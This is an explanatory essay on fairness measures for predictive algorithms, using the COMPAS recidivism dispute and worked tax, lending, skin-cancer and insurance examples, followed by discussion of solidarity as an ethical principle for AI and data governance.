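Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, both took up the question because of an argument over COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe to predict reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica described a young woman who, with a friend, took a child's bike and scooter. COMPAS rated her 8 out of 10 for risk, and she did not reoffend. A man with two armed robberies on his record scored 3 and later committed grand theft.

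The accusation rested on many more cases than those two defendants. ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets, and counted any score above "low" as a flag. The figures below are calculated from their published counts.

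| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates, which were almost twice as high for Black defendants. Northpointe replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups, and the false discovery rates support this. Other researchers who defended the tool showed that its scores were well calibrated. Both sides' figures were correct, because they divided the same wrong flags by different totals.

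Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had ignored base rates, which do explain much of the gap. Even if COMPAS's true positive rate and false discovery rate had been equal for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9. The rest of the gap arose mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. A single cut-off tends to produce this difference when one group generally has higher scores, because more of its members score above the cut-off whether or not they go on to reoffend.

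ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the finding in two further ways. First, in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score. This answers the complaint about base rates, but other responses to the COMPAS questionnaire, which the model left out, could account for some of the difference. Second, ProPublica wrongly inferred from a statistic called the likelihood ratio that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. By its own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and the increase was larger for white defendants because they started from lower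 odds.

Northpointe and ProPublica also disagreed about the cut-off. Northpointe objected to counting "medium" scores as flags because this inflated the false positive rates. But when ProPublica counted only "high" scores, the disparity grew to three to one.

### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova's result concerns flags. If two groups have different base rates and the same false discovery rate, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. The equation leaves one useful exception, a system that never flags anyone wrongly, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. Such a system need not be perfect. If the tax office flagged only the people it was certain about, it might catch half of the underpayers in each group and never accuse an honest taxpayer. (A system whose flags are always wrong escapes the result as well,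 but nobody would want one.)

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The scores must be calibrated as probabilities within each group. People who have the predicted property must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

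The tax example shows why. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who underpaid, which is 500 in C and 200 in D. Let x be the average score of honest taxpayers and y the average score of underpayers, which must be the same in both groups. Then:

- in C, 500x + 500y = 500, so x + y = 1;
- in D, 800x + 200y = 200, so 4x + y = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every honest taxpayer therefore scores 0 and every underpayer scores 1, so the model never makes a mistake. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which meets the conditions but is useless for choosing whom to investigate. With equal base rates, a model can therefore meet the three conditions without being perfect, but it may still fail them.

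Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration. It requires the average score to be the same in both groups, but calibrated scores must average 0.5 in C and 0.2 in D. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that none of these conflicts depends on using a computer, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face them too.

### How much room the results leave

The theorems prove only that certain measures cannot all be equal across groups at once. They do not prove that every gain on one measure worsens another, though people sometimes read them that way. Suppose an earlier version of the tax model had wrongly flagged 200 people in C because of a fault in how it read one group's forms. The false discovery rate would have been 33% in C and 20% in D, and the false positive rate 40% in C and 5% in D. Fixing the fault removes 100 wrong flags, which closes the gap in false discovery rates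 and narrows the gap in false positive rates from 35 points to 15, without making anyone in D worse off.

Beyond that point the office does have to choose. It could equalize the false positive rates in several ways, which have very different effects on taxpayers.

| Change | FPR in C and D | TPR in C and D | FDR in C and D | Effect on taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | |
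| Flag far fewer people in C | 5%, 5% | 20%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 75 fewer wrong flags in C, but 300 more underpayers escape |
| Flag more honest people in D | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 50% | 120 more wrong flags in D |
| Predict better in C | 5%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 6%, 20% | 75 fewer wrong flags in C |

Flagging more honest people in D is levelling down, since it helps nobody in C. Better prediction in C harms no honest taxpayer, and it creates a gap in false discovery rates only because C's rate has fallen. An office that insisted on equal false discovery rates would have to reject or undo that improvement. Better prediction may be unavailable, or may require the office to collect intrusive data about people in C.

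Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As a system gets closer to meeting all three conditions, it must get closer either to perfect prediction or to equal base rates. Small departures from equality are still possible, and Chouldechova's calculations for COMPAS suggest that they can make a large difference. If flags had to be equally reliable for Black and white defendants, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. If reliability could differ by even five percentage points, the range of possible error rates would be quite wide. On ProPublica's counts, if Black defendants had exactly the same error rates as white defendants, about 30% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants would be people who did not reoffend.

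Chouldechova thinks accepting such a gap may be the best approach in some cases, and notes that a court could create it by using a different cut-off for each group. Defenders of equal treatment would call separate cut-offs direct discrimination, regardless of their effect on error rates.

### Which idea of justice each measure expresses

All of these measures can be defended as treating like cases alike, but they differ in which cases count as alike. Under calibration and the false discovery rate, people are alike if the evidence about them indicates the same risk. This is close to the principle of equal treatment regardless of group. It also suits a decision-maker, who needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that officials given uncalibrated scores would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their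 group.

The false positive rate compares people by what they actually do. An honest taxpayer in C and one in D are alike because both paid in full, even if the evidence made one look suspicious. Honest members of the group with higher scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The true positive rate applies the same reasoning to people who have the property, and it matters most when selection is a benefit. In lending, for instance, it compares applicants who would repay. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his co-authors called equality on this measure "equality of opportunity", but it requires much less than Rawls did, because it does not measure whether everyone had a fair chance to become someone who would repay.

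Statistical parity disregards differences in both risk and conduct. That can be reasonable if past injustice produced the difference in base rates, if nobody trusts the records, or if the aim is to share the burden of scrutiny, as in Binns's example of airport security. Chouldechova finds statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The impact ratio compares the same selection rates, but under American employment law a gap leads to a demand for reasons, and an employer may keep a valid test despite the gap.

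The false positive share measures how heavily wrongful suspicion falls on a group as a whole. Amsterdam chose it for a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. It fits Anderson's concern with people's standing, because a community in which one person in ten has faced a groundless investigation may feel like a community of suspects. But the measure can differ between groups even when honest people in each are equally likely to be flagged. If the tax office wrongly flagged 10% of honest taxpayers in each group, the false positive share would be 5% in C and 8% in D, because a larger proportion of D is honest.

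None of the measures reflects luck egalitarianism or the priority view, because none takes into account whether people chose the circumstances that raised their scores or how badly off they were to begin with.

Brusseau (2021), in *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics*, interprets the COMPAS dispute as a clash between fairness and solidarity. In his view, Northpointe stood for fairness because it gave equal scores to people who were equally likely to reoffend, and ProPublica stood for solidarity because it wanted to help the group that suffered most from needless detention. He thinks no argument could appeal to both sides. This overstates the gap between them. ProPublica's complaint can also be read as an appeal to fairness, since ProPublica compared Black and white defendants who did not reoffend and objected that COMPAS treated them differently. Equal false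 positive rates are also a poor test of solidarity, because a court could achieve them by detaining more white defendants who would not have reoffended.

### What no measure captures

Every measure that counts errors takes the recorded outcome as the truth. COMPAS's critics and defenders both wanted to know who reoffended, but they had records only of who was arrested. Chouldechova cites federal figures from 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as law-abiding may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way. In the tax example, suppose that half of group D had underpaid but investigators recognised only 200 of the 500 cases. Some of D's 40 "false positives" would then have underpaid, and the model would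 have missed hundreds of underpayers recorded as honest, but no calculation on the recorded figures could reveal these errors.

Equality between groups also doesn't show that a system is worth using. A tax office that flagged 30% of people at random would achieve statistical parity, and on average its true and false positive rates would be 30% in both groups. But it would waste investigators' time and subject honest people to investigations for no reason. COMPAS did better than chance, but ProPublica found that only 61% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend, and only 20% of those it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime did so. Whether that is good enough to keep somebody in jail before trial depends on what a court may do to people because of a prediction. Even if every measure were equal between groups, the court might not be entitled to do anything on that basis.

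The measures also count each wrong flag as one error, however much it harms the person. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's rates, if the choice were between release and twelve months in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. If a flag meant one extra meeting with a supervisor, the average difference would be about a fifth of a meeting. A flag can even be an advantage. Chouldechova gives the example of a risk score that the federal courts use to direct efforts to help people avoid reoffending. In that case, the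 people with most reason to complain may be those wrongly rated as low risk, because they miss out on the help.

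## What does solidarity mean, and what does it add to justice?

Closing a gap between groups usually leaves someone worse off. A lender that helps people without savings has to absorb more defaults, and a tax office that flags fewer honest people may miss more underpayers. Measures of fairness can reveal the gap and theories of justice can determine who should bear the loss, but neither makes anyone willing to bear it. Solidarity concerns that willingness. The word goes back to *in solidum*, which Roman lawyers used for a sum that several people owed jointly.

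### Carrying costs for others

Prainsack and Buyx (2016), in *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity*, define solidarity as an "enacted commitment" to carry the costs of assisting others with whom one recognises "similarity in a relevant respect". Solidarity therefore requires action, and sympathy alone is not enough. The costs can be time, effort, emotion or money, and acts of solidarity range from giving up a seat on a bus to donating an organ. People who act in solidarity may also benefit, as long as self-interest is not their main motive.

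The similarity only has to matter in the particular situation. In one of Prainsack and Buyx's examples, a woman helps a colleague study for an exam because she knows what it is like to dread one. Their differences in politics or religion are irrelevant. But if she thought of her colleague mainly as a member of an elite she despised, she might not help at all. Similarity therefore depends on how the helper sees the other person, which public debate influences. People who constantly hear what immigrants cost will notice differences, while those who hear how hard immigrants work are more likely to notice what they share. Starting from similarity also separates solidarity from charity, which starts from the difference between someone who has plenty and someone in need.

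If the lender with 200 applicants and money for 100 loans chose by lottery instead of putting applicants with savings first, it could expect ten defaults instead of five. If each default costs €900, the lottery adds €4,500 in losses, or €50 for each of the 90 borrowers who repay. Those borrowers act in solidarity if they agree to pay the extra €50 because any of them might have been born without savings, but not if the lender hides the same charge in its interest rate.

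Prainsack and Buyx first set out their definition in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Solidarity* (2011), which divides solidarity into three tiers. At the first, individuals help each other, like two passengers on a delayed flight who will both miss a connection. At the second, helping becomes normal within a group, as when people with the same disease share information and raise money for research. At the third, contracts or laws formalise the practice, as in a welfare state. In lending, a woman might guarantee her neighbour's loan, a credit club might cover its members' missed payments, and a legislature might set up a guarantee fund that all borrowers pay into.

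According to the 2011 report, the third tier never exists unless the lower ones came first. The 2016 article makes the weaker claim that it has often grown out of them. Laws can also outlast the attitudes behind them. Someone who pays into a guarantee fund only to avoid a fine supports an institution of solidarity without practising solidarity herself. Most proposals for AI are for laws and institutions, which voters may soon repeal if few people feel the bond behind them.

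### What solidarity could require of designers

In 2023 Rudschies examined whether designers of AI systems could follow a principle of solidarity. Drawing on sociology, philosophy and other fields, she identified five elements of solidarity. People must have a relationship with each other, and something must connect them, such as a shared identity, a shared goal or dependence on one another. They must be aware of this connection and recognise that it matters to them. They also need a motive, which Rudschies finds in the philosopher Axel Honneth's idea of mutual recognition, meaning that people respect each other's rights and value each other's contributions. They must also accept duties to each other, including a duty to carry a fair share of the burdens.

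The first three elements are hard to find in AI design. An AI system cannot be in solidarity with anyone, so the relationship has to be between people, such as the engineers and the people their system affects. A diagnostic tool for one hospital affects a fairly clear group, but a social media platform's algorithms may affect people all over the world. Designers can list the people affected by the intended use, but somebody may later use the system for another purpose and affect others. A shared goal of benefiting from AI might connect all these people, but they may disagree about what counts as a benefit.

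Engineers may also not think of themselves as bound to people they never meet. Rudschies describes a study by Katie Shilton in which engineers gave little thought to privacy until they had to test their products with their own data. Inviting the people affected to take part in design might also make engineers more aware of them, but budgets and customers may not allow the time.

Rudschies concludes that solidarity works better as a perspective for making design decisions than as a description of how designers and users relate. The last two elements then lead to three demands on designers:

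- the system must not violate human rights;
- it must not restrict people's opportunities to pursue their own goals in life, and designers must take account of the interests and needs of those affected;
- its harms and benefits must be justly distributed.

The first demand adds little where human rights law already applies. The second is too strong if taken literally, because a lender with 100 loans and 200 applicants must frustrate somebody's plans. The third is the most useful, because it requires designers to ask who gains and who loses, as well as whether total benefit exceeds total harm. In Rudschies's example, a company collects health data through an AI system and sells it to private insurers, who charge more to people with genetic predispositions. Solidarity would rule out the sale, even if healthy users gained from it. A theory of justice could also rule it out, but Rudschies adds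 that the better-off should be ready to give up a benefit when it would burden more vulnerable people.

### Arguments for making it an AI principle

Luengo-Oroz (2019), in *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can meet the usual ethical standards and still leave many people worse off. For example, an insurer might use a system's accurate prediction of a deadly cancer to refuse cover, or a system might work exactly as its designers promised and automate millions of jobs. Luengo-Oroz therefore wants solidarity to require that societies share the prosperity and burdens AI creates, and that they assess its long-term effects before deploying it, so that no group of people becomes economically "irrelevant".

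Luengo-Oroz's proposals for sharing prosperity include a tax on robots or automation, free public AI models for purposes such as managing pandemics, and royalties for people whose data trains AI. A doctor who helped train a model to diagnose a disease would be paid each time somebody used it. To share burdens, countries could declare a global AI emergency and receive help, for example if thousands of fake videos of ethnic violence circulated on election day. The shorter version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* keeps these proposals but leaves out the warning about irrelevance.

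Royalties fit awkwardly with solidarity. The doctor would receive money because she contributed something valuable, which is closer to a wage than to help from people who share her situation. Someone who lost their job to AI but never produced any useful training data would get nothing. A tax on automation could help that person, provided the government spent the revenue on people who lost out.

*Data justice and data solidarity* (Braun and Hummel, 2022) begins with a gap in how AI ethics treats justice. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, for instance, borrowed from the four standard principles of medical ethics but replaced justice with fairness. Braun and Hummel think this risks losing at least three things. One is recognition, such as respect for a minority's culture for its own sake. Another is attention to oppression, including the exclusion of people from decisions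 about their lives. The third is action to overcome injustice, since a system that avoids making inequality worse may still not reduce it. A lender could equalise every error rate and still give group B no say in how its model defines a good borrower.

They argue that even a full account of justice needs solidarity to have any effect. Solidarity helps people detect injustice. A woman who is refused a loan may put it down to bad luck until she compares experiences with others like her and sees a pattern. Solidarity can also lead people to act on what they already know. Data showed that COVID-19 was hitting Black and Indigenous communities in North America especially hard, but authorities often allocated vaccines without considering social disadvantage. This example supports the claim that data alone is not enough, but it does not show that more solidarity would have changed the allocation.

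Braun and Hummel also accept that solidarity can do harm. People who used contact-tracing apps to protect others created records of who had met whom, and during the protests after George Floyd's murder there was some concern that police might use such data to investigate demonstrators. People can also feel solidarity with the privileged and help to keep others out. On this view, solidarity promotes justice only when people guide it by standards of justice, so it cannot replace a theory of what people deserve.

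### Data solidarity

The most developed proposals are known as data solidarity. *Data Solidarity* (Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that data about some people can affect others. If researchers found that people who buy sports goods online are more likely to default on their mortgages, a bank could use the finding against customers who never shared any data with the researchers. Asking each person for consent would not protect those customers. Prainsack and colleagues therefore want societies to share the risks of data use, and to regulate data based on how it is used rather than its type.

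| Public value | Risk of harm | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A health body studies supermarket sales to improve school meals | Support it with public money or lighter rules |
| Low | Low | A clothing company tailors its advertising | Return part of the profit to the public |
| High | High | A transport company uses location data to plan trains, but might also raise peak fares for poorer passengers | Stop it unless the risk can be reduced |
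| Low | High | A social media company learns how to make people who post hateful content more active | Ban it, with heavy fines |

A company could return profits through a tax on its use of data or through a benefit-sharing agreement. These agreements are common in mining, where companies may pay royalties to nearby communities, build roads or guarantee jobs. A data company might instead share its findings, for instance by telling people which of their online activities lower their credit scores. But it is much harder to say which community a data company owes, because it has no equivalent of the people living near a mine. Taxing data has a similar problem, because companies can easily move it between countries. Prainsack and colleagues would exempt individuals, smaller businesses and uses with high public value.

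They also propose "harm mitigation bodies" for people whom data use has harmed. A person would not have to prove that anyone broke the law or show who caused the harm, which is often impossible when many companies hold copies of the same data. All organisations that control data would help fund these bodies. The model is Vienna's patient advocacy office, which negotiates settlements with hospitals and can pay up to €100,000 when a patient cannot prove malpractice. The office also identifies doctors who attract repeated complaints. But the city's medical chamber has regularly refused it access to files, and the maximum payment in other Austrian states can be as low as €20,000.

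Compensating people harmed by data use, regardless of fault, is closer to Prainsack and Buyx's definition of solidarity than taxing companies is. Members of the public accept some risk from data use and support those who are harmed. A company that pays a data tax may feel no bond with anyone. The argument for the tax is partly about justice, because the company profits from data the public helped create and infrastructure the public paid for.

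Data solidarity conflicts with Luengo-Oroz's proposal for royalties. Prainsack and colleagues oppose paying individuals for their data because poor people would be under pressure to sell their privacy, while rich people could keep theirs by paying with money instead. They want communities or nations to own data collectively and decide what companies may do with it. Luengo-Oroz could reply that collective ownership gives a writer nothing when a machine imitates her style, unless her community decides to compensate her.

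Sorting data uses into four types requires someone to judge their public value. Researchers in Vienna built an online questionnaire, PLUTO, to help with this. It has 21 questions in four categories, according to the University of Vienna's *Public Value Assessment Tool online!* (2023). Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues report in *PLUTO* (2026) that a key challenge was turning qualitative judgements of benefit and risk into numbers. A lender that filled in the questionnaire itself would have a reason to rate its scoring model as valuable to the public. Prainsack and colleagues anticipate this and suggest demanding more detailed evidence from large businesses.

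Governments have been slower to take up the idea. In a policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum of Brazil's G20 presidency, Prainsack and two co-authors recommended extending data solidarity to AI and trying it first in healthcare. In an interview for ICT&Health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack said the European Union had missed a chance to build data solidarity into the European Health Data Space, its system for sharing health records.

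### Skin cancer and the line between fairness and solidarity

In most cases fairness and solidarity recommend the same thing, so it is hard to tell which principle a decision rests on. Brusseau describes a Danish system that analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It worked best for callers who spoke Danish, and its training data also represented Swedish and English well, but speakers of other languages risked getting less help. Fairness requires the system to work equally well for patients with the same heart condition, since the language they speak doesn't affect their heart. Solidarity requires more work on the neglected languages because those callers have the least. Under either principle the developers should add languages, although in practice they concentrated on the ones common in Copenhagen.

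Brusseau separates the two principles with a German system that estimates from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He uses Aristotle's definition of fairness, under which equals receive equal treatment and unequals receive unequal treatment in proportion to their differences. Solidarity for him means leaving no one behind and giving the most to those who have least, so it is closer to Rawls's difference principle than to Prainsack and Buyx's definition. The argument then runs as follows:

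1. The system works better on lighter skin, partly because its training data contains more images of it.
2. People with lighter skin get skin cancer more often.
3. The two groups are therefore unequal in their need for the system, so fairness permits it to serve them unequally. Developers should keep improving it for everyone without trying to close the gap.
4. Solidarity requires them to concentrate on darker skin until the system works equally well for all, even if this makes healthcare worse overall.

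Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lighter-skinned patients, of whom 20 have cancer, and 1,000 darker-skinned patients, of whom two do. The system catches 90% of the cancers in the lighter-skinned group and 50% in the darker-skinned group, so it misses two cancers in the first and one in the second. The developers can afford one more set of images. Images of lighter skin would raise that group's detection rate to 95% and catch one more cancer. Images of darker skin would raise that group's rate to 80%, but catch only 0.6 more cancers on average, because so few people in the group have the disease. Choosing images of darker skin would mean missing more cancers in total than choosing images of lighter skin.

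The third step is the weak one. It treats patients as unequal because their groups face different risks, but a darker-skinned woman who has skin cancer needs a diagnosis just as much as a lighter-skinned woman who has it. If we judge fairness by comparing people who have the disease, as the true positive rate does, then 90% for one group and 50% for the other is unfair. The images of lighter skin would help to catch more cancers, but that is an argument from efficiency. So the case shows that helping the worst-served group can conflict with helping the most people, but not that helping the most people is fairer.

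Brusseau uses Simone de Beauvoir's play *Who Shall Die?* to illustrate an extreme form of solidarity. In the play, a besieged town without enough food for everybody launches a suicidal attack together rather than choose who will eat. By analogy, nobody would use the skin-cancer system until it worked equally well for all, which would be levelling down. Solidarity as Prainsack and Buyx define it does not require this, because withholding the system would assist nobody.

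Brusseau's claim that ProPublica stood for solidarity in the COMPAS dispute is doubtful too. According to him, ProPublica's remedy is to release flagged Black defendants until their false positive rate falls to the white rate. But he also says the worst-off are people whom courts jail even though they would not have reoffended. By ProPublica's count, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 800 Black defendants and 350 white ones, and this remedy does nothing for the 350 white defendants. Giving the most to those who have least would suggest raising the risk-score cut-off for everyone, or helping anybody who loses a job while in jail.

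It is also unclear who would be taking on a burden for whom. Releasing more flagged defendants would probably lead to some additional crimes, and the victims would not have agreed to bear that harm. A better example of solidarity would be taxpayers paying for supervision and support so that courts could safely release more people.

Brusseau's cases also don't show that fairness and solidarity are as incomparable as "rain and Mondays". People who disagree about the skin-cancer system can still agree that a missed cancer is bad, and they may change their minds when they learn how many cancers the system would miss under each plan. If buying images of darker skin led to one extra missed cancer in a century, few people would object.

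### Objections and replies

Critics often call solidarity too vague to guide anyone. Luengo-Oroz himself complains that the few AI documents that mention it define it loosely, and cites the Montreal Declaration's call for systems "compatible with maintaining the bonds of solidarity among people". Forst, in *Solidarity*, answers this kind of worry by distinguishing a concept from its conceptions. The concept is that people stand by each other because of a common cause or identity, and socialists, Christians and nationalists have different conceptions of it. Justice also has competing conceptions, such as those of luck egalitarians and Rawlsians. In Progress Educational Trust's *What do research biobanks, social media and the NHS have in common?*, Prainsack and Buyx say they wrote their definition partly to answer the charge of vagueness. The definition makes clear that we should look for who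 pays, for whom and why, but it sets no amount, so a designer would still not know whether €50 per borrower was too little or too much.

A second objection is that solidarity adds nothing to justice. If people without savings deserve a better chance of a loan, justice already requires someone to provide it, and if they don't, solidarity seems to oblige nobody to help. One reply is that solidarity motivates people to do what justice requires. Prainsack and colleagues think that solidarity, once it grows into institutions, can help counteract injustice, though they do not offer it as a replacement for justice. Solidarity can also be a reason to help when justice may not require it. If a member of a credit club gambles away his savings, a luck egalitarian may say that nobody owes him anything, but the other members can still cover his payments because he is one of them. Conversely, a refused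 applicant may have a just claim even though nobody feels any bond with her.

That last case raises the most serious objection, that solidarity needs a group and so leaves outsiders without help. A credit club might be generous to its members because it admits only people with steady jobs. Prainsack (2021) makes the same criticism of some data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and control it together, because they can encourage "exclusive or even elitist forms of in-group solidarity". Defenders reply that the group can expand to include outsiders. The philosopher Richard Rorty, whom Prainsack and Buyx discuss, thought people create solidarity by learning to imagine strangers as fellow sufferers. But people may fail to imagine this of exactly those who need help most, and if similarity is subjective, nobody makes a factual mistake by failing to see it. A lender or a state therefore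 needs a principle of justice to protect people its members do not care about.

Others object that solidarity cannot be one-sided. If it rests on mutual recognition, engineers cannot be in solidarity with users who would do nothing for them and may not know they exist. Rudschies raises this difficulty herself, and it is one reason she treats solidarity as a perspective. Prainsack and Buyx answer instead that in any particular case help goes to whoever is vulnerable at the time, and that reciprocity matters mainly for keeping institutions going. Reciprocity can also be indirect, so a borrower who pays into a guarantee fund today may later get help from people she has never met. This works for funds that cover everyone, but less well for a company and its users, because the company will rarely need their help.

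Finally, designers may lack the authority to impose solidarity. An engineer who decides that careful borrowers should pay €50 for the sake of others is making tax policy without having been elected. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) takes solidarity as one of four basic values from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and proposes that designers work out its meaning with the people affected. Together they would translate the value into norms and then into specific design requirements, recording their reasons at each step so that others could challenge them. Borrowers could discuss the €50 charge and vote on it, but applicants the lender refused would also need a say, and a design workshop could not raise a tax or bind other lenders. Rudschies concedes that such questions, including whether to deploy some systems at all, need political decisions.

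Organisations that use AI but do not develop it have more limited options. According to heise online's *Solidarity in the AI Era*, the German association D64 and nearly 20 other civil-society groups recommend choosing open models, keeping AI out of sensitive areas such as hiring, and insisting on fair conditions for the workers who label training data. Organisations can make these choices themselves, though a small charity that changes its chatbot is unlikely to affect those workers' pay.

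### Do people want it?

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested how much users value solidarity compared with ten other principles from the 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues. They recruited 829 people online, with 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined seeking medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, and chose eleven times between two AI systems, each with four ethical features picked at random from the eleven principles. The researchers used these choices to estimate a coefficient for each principle, with solidarity set at zero.

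The last column below converts each coefficient into the share of people who would choose a system with that feature over one with solidarity, if the other three features were the same.

| Principle | Coefficient | Share preferring it to solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | 56% |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | 54% |
| Transparency | 0.155 | 54% |
| Trust | 0.150 | 54% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 0.144 | 54% |
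| Responsibility | 0.124 | 53% |
| Dignity | 0.077 | 52% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 0.076 | 52% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.049 | 51% |
| Sustainability | 0.016 | 50% |

Solidarity came last, although the gap between it and sustainability could be due to chance. It ranked low in all four countries. For loans, justice and fairness overtook privacy as the most popular principle.

The result is weaker than the ranking suggests. Even privacy would beat solidarity by only 56 to 44. The researchers also grouped participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group, at 47%, hardly distinguished between the principles, and in that group only responsibility did significantly better than solidarity. The zero is also only a reference point. Every system had exactly four features, so the experiment could show which principles people preferred to solidarity, but not whether they preferred solidarity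 to nothing.

Participants were also choosing as customers, each picking a system for their own treatment, loan or course. Solidarity is mostly about what people will do for others, so a customer could rank it last and still vote for a tax on data companies or a fund for people whom AI has harmed. Neither policy was part of the experiment. Participants also didn't have to give anything up, so the results can't show how many borrowers would pay the extra €50.

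## Should insurance charge each person for their own risk?

Anyone who buys insurance and never claims has paid for other people's losses, whether or not they think of it as solidarity. People disagree about how much each person should pay. Under actuarial fairness, each person's premium should match their expected cost. Under solidarity, people at low risk should pay somewhat more so that people at high risk can afford cover. *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020) uses the proceedings of an American actuarial society to show how the profession moved during the twentieth century from a collective idea of fairness towards fitting premiums to individual risks.

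### A pool of 100 people

Suppose 100 people could each lose €10,000. In any year, 90 of them have a 1% chance of the loss and the other ten have a 10% chance. An insurer can expect to pay €9,000 in claims to the low-risk people and €10,000 to the high-risk people, or €19,000 in total. Leaving aside its costs and profit, it could collect that sum in two ways.

| | Each low-risk person pays | Each high-risk person pays |
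|---|---|---|
| Premiums matched to risk | €100 | €1,000 |
| Pooled premium | €190 | €190 |

Pooling costs each low-risk person €90 and saves each high-risk person €810.

If people are free to leave, the pool may collapse. Say 45 of the low-risk people would pay up to €180 for cover and the other 45 would pay up to €250. At a premium of €190, the first 45 drop out. Expected claims fall to €14,500, but only 55 people remain to share them, so the premium rises to about €264. The remaining low-risk people then leave too, and the ten high-risk people have to pay €1,000 each. Economists call this adverse selection. It leaves 90 people uninsured, although each would have paid more than the €100 their cover costs.

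Low-risk people can also leave for a rival insurer, which might offer them cover for €110 if it could identify them. Compulsory insurance stops people from going without cover, but stopping them from switching to this rival takes a ban on using the data that lets it offer the lower price. A stable pool may therefore need both rules, as well as a duty to accept every applicant, since an insurer that can't charge high-risk people more would rather refuse them. According to *How can the regulator show evidence of (no) risk selection*, most health insurance regulators require people to buy cover and insurers to accept them.

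*A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization* reports that Dutch basic health insurers must charge everyone the same premium for the same product, while Switzerland allows some variation by age and region. Insurers can still avoid expensive customers through selective advertising and poor provision of the services that high-risk people prefer, according to *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets*. Regulators try to remove the incentive to do this by compensating insurers that take on more high-risk customers.

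### What better prediction changes

Machine learning can divide the pool more finely. A model might use driving data to split the 90 low-risk people into 45 with a 0.5% chance of a loss and 45 with a 1.5% chance, with matched premiums of €50 and €150. An insurer with this model could offer the safest 45 people cover for €60. Its competitors would lose these customers and have to raise their prices or buy a similar model. Prices can therefore become more individual even if most insurers would have preferred to keep them as they were.

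The model might also split the ten high-risk people into five with a 2% chance and five with an 18% chance. Five people who used to pay €1,000 would pay €200, but the other five would pay €1,800 and might have to go without cover. If a model could predict perfectly who would suffer a loss, those people's premiums would be €10,000, everyone else's would be zero, and insurance would no longer exist.

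Actuarial fairness does not determine how finely insurers should divide people into groups. Insurers cannot observe a person's own risk, so they estimate it from how often people with similar records have claimed. A woman may have a 1% risk of making a €10,000 claim when judged by her age and postcode, but a 0.5% risk once the insurer also has her driving data. The premium that matches her expected cost is €100 on the first estimate and €50 on the second.

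### Arguments for matching premiums to risk

Defenders of actuarial fairness object that pooling forces a low-risk cleaner to pay an extra €90 to help a high-risk lawyer. If society wants to help people at high risk, they argue, it could raise the €8,100 through taxes, which take account of income. The consultancy Oxera makes a similar case in *Risk-based pricing* (2018), preferring incentives and safety nets that leave insurers largely free to set prices. But legislators may never fund the safety net, leaving high-risk people to pay €1,000 or go uninsured.

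Matched premiums also reward people for reducing their risk. Suppose a high-risk man could spend €300 a year on a device that lowered his chance of a loss from 10% to 1%. With matched premiums, his premium would fall by €900, so he would buy the device. A pool would spread the same saving over 100 people, so his premium would fall by only €9. But this argument applies only to risks that people can change. A pool can also reward people for using the device or having an accident-free record, while ignoring traits such as sex.

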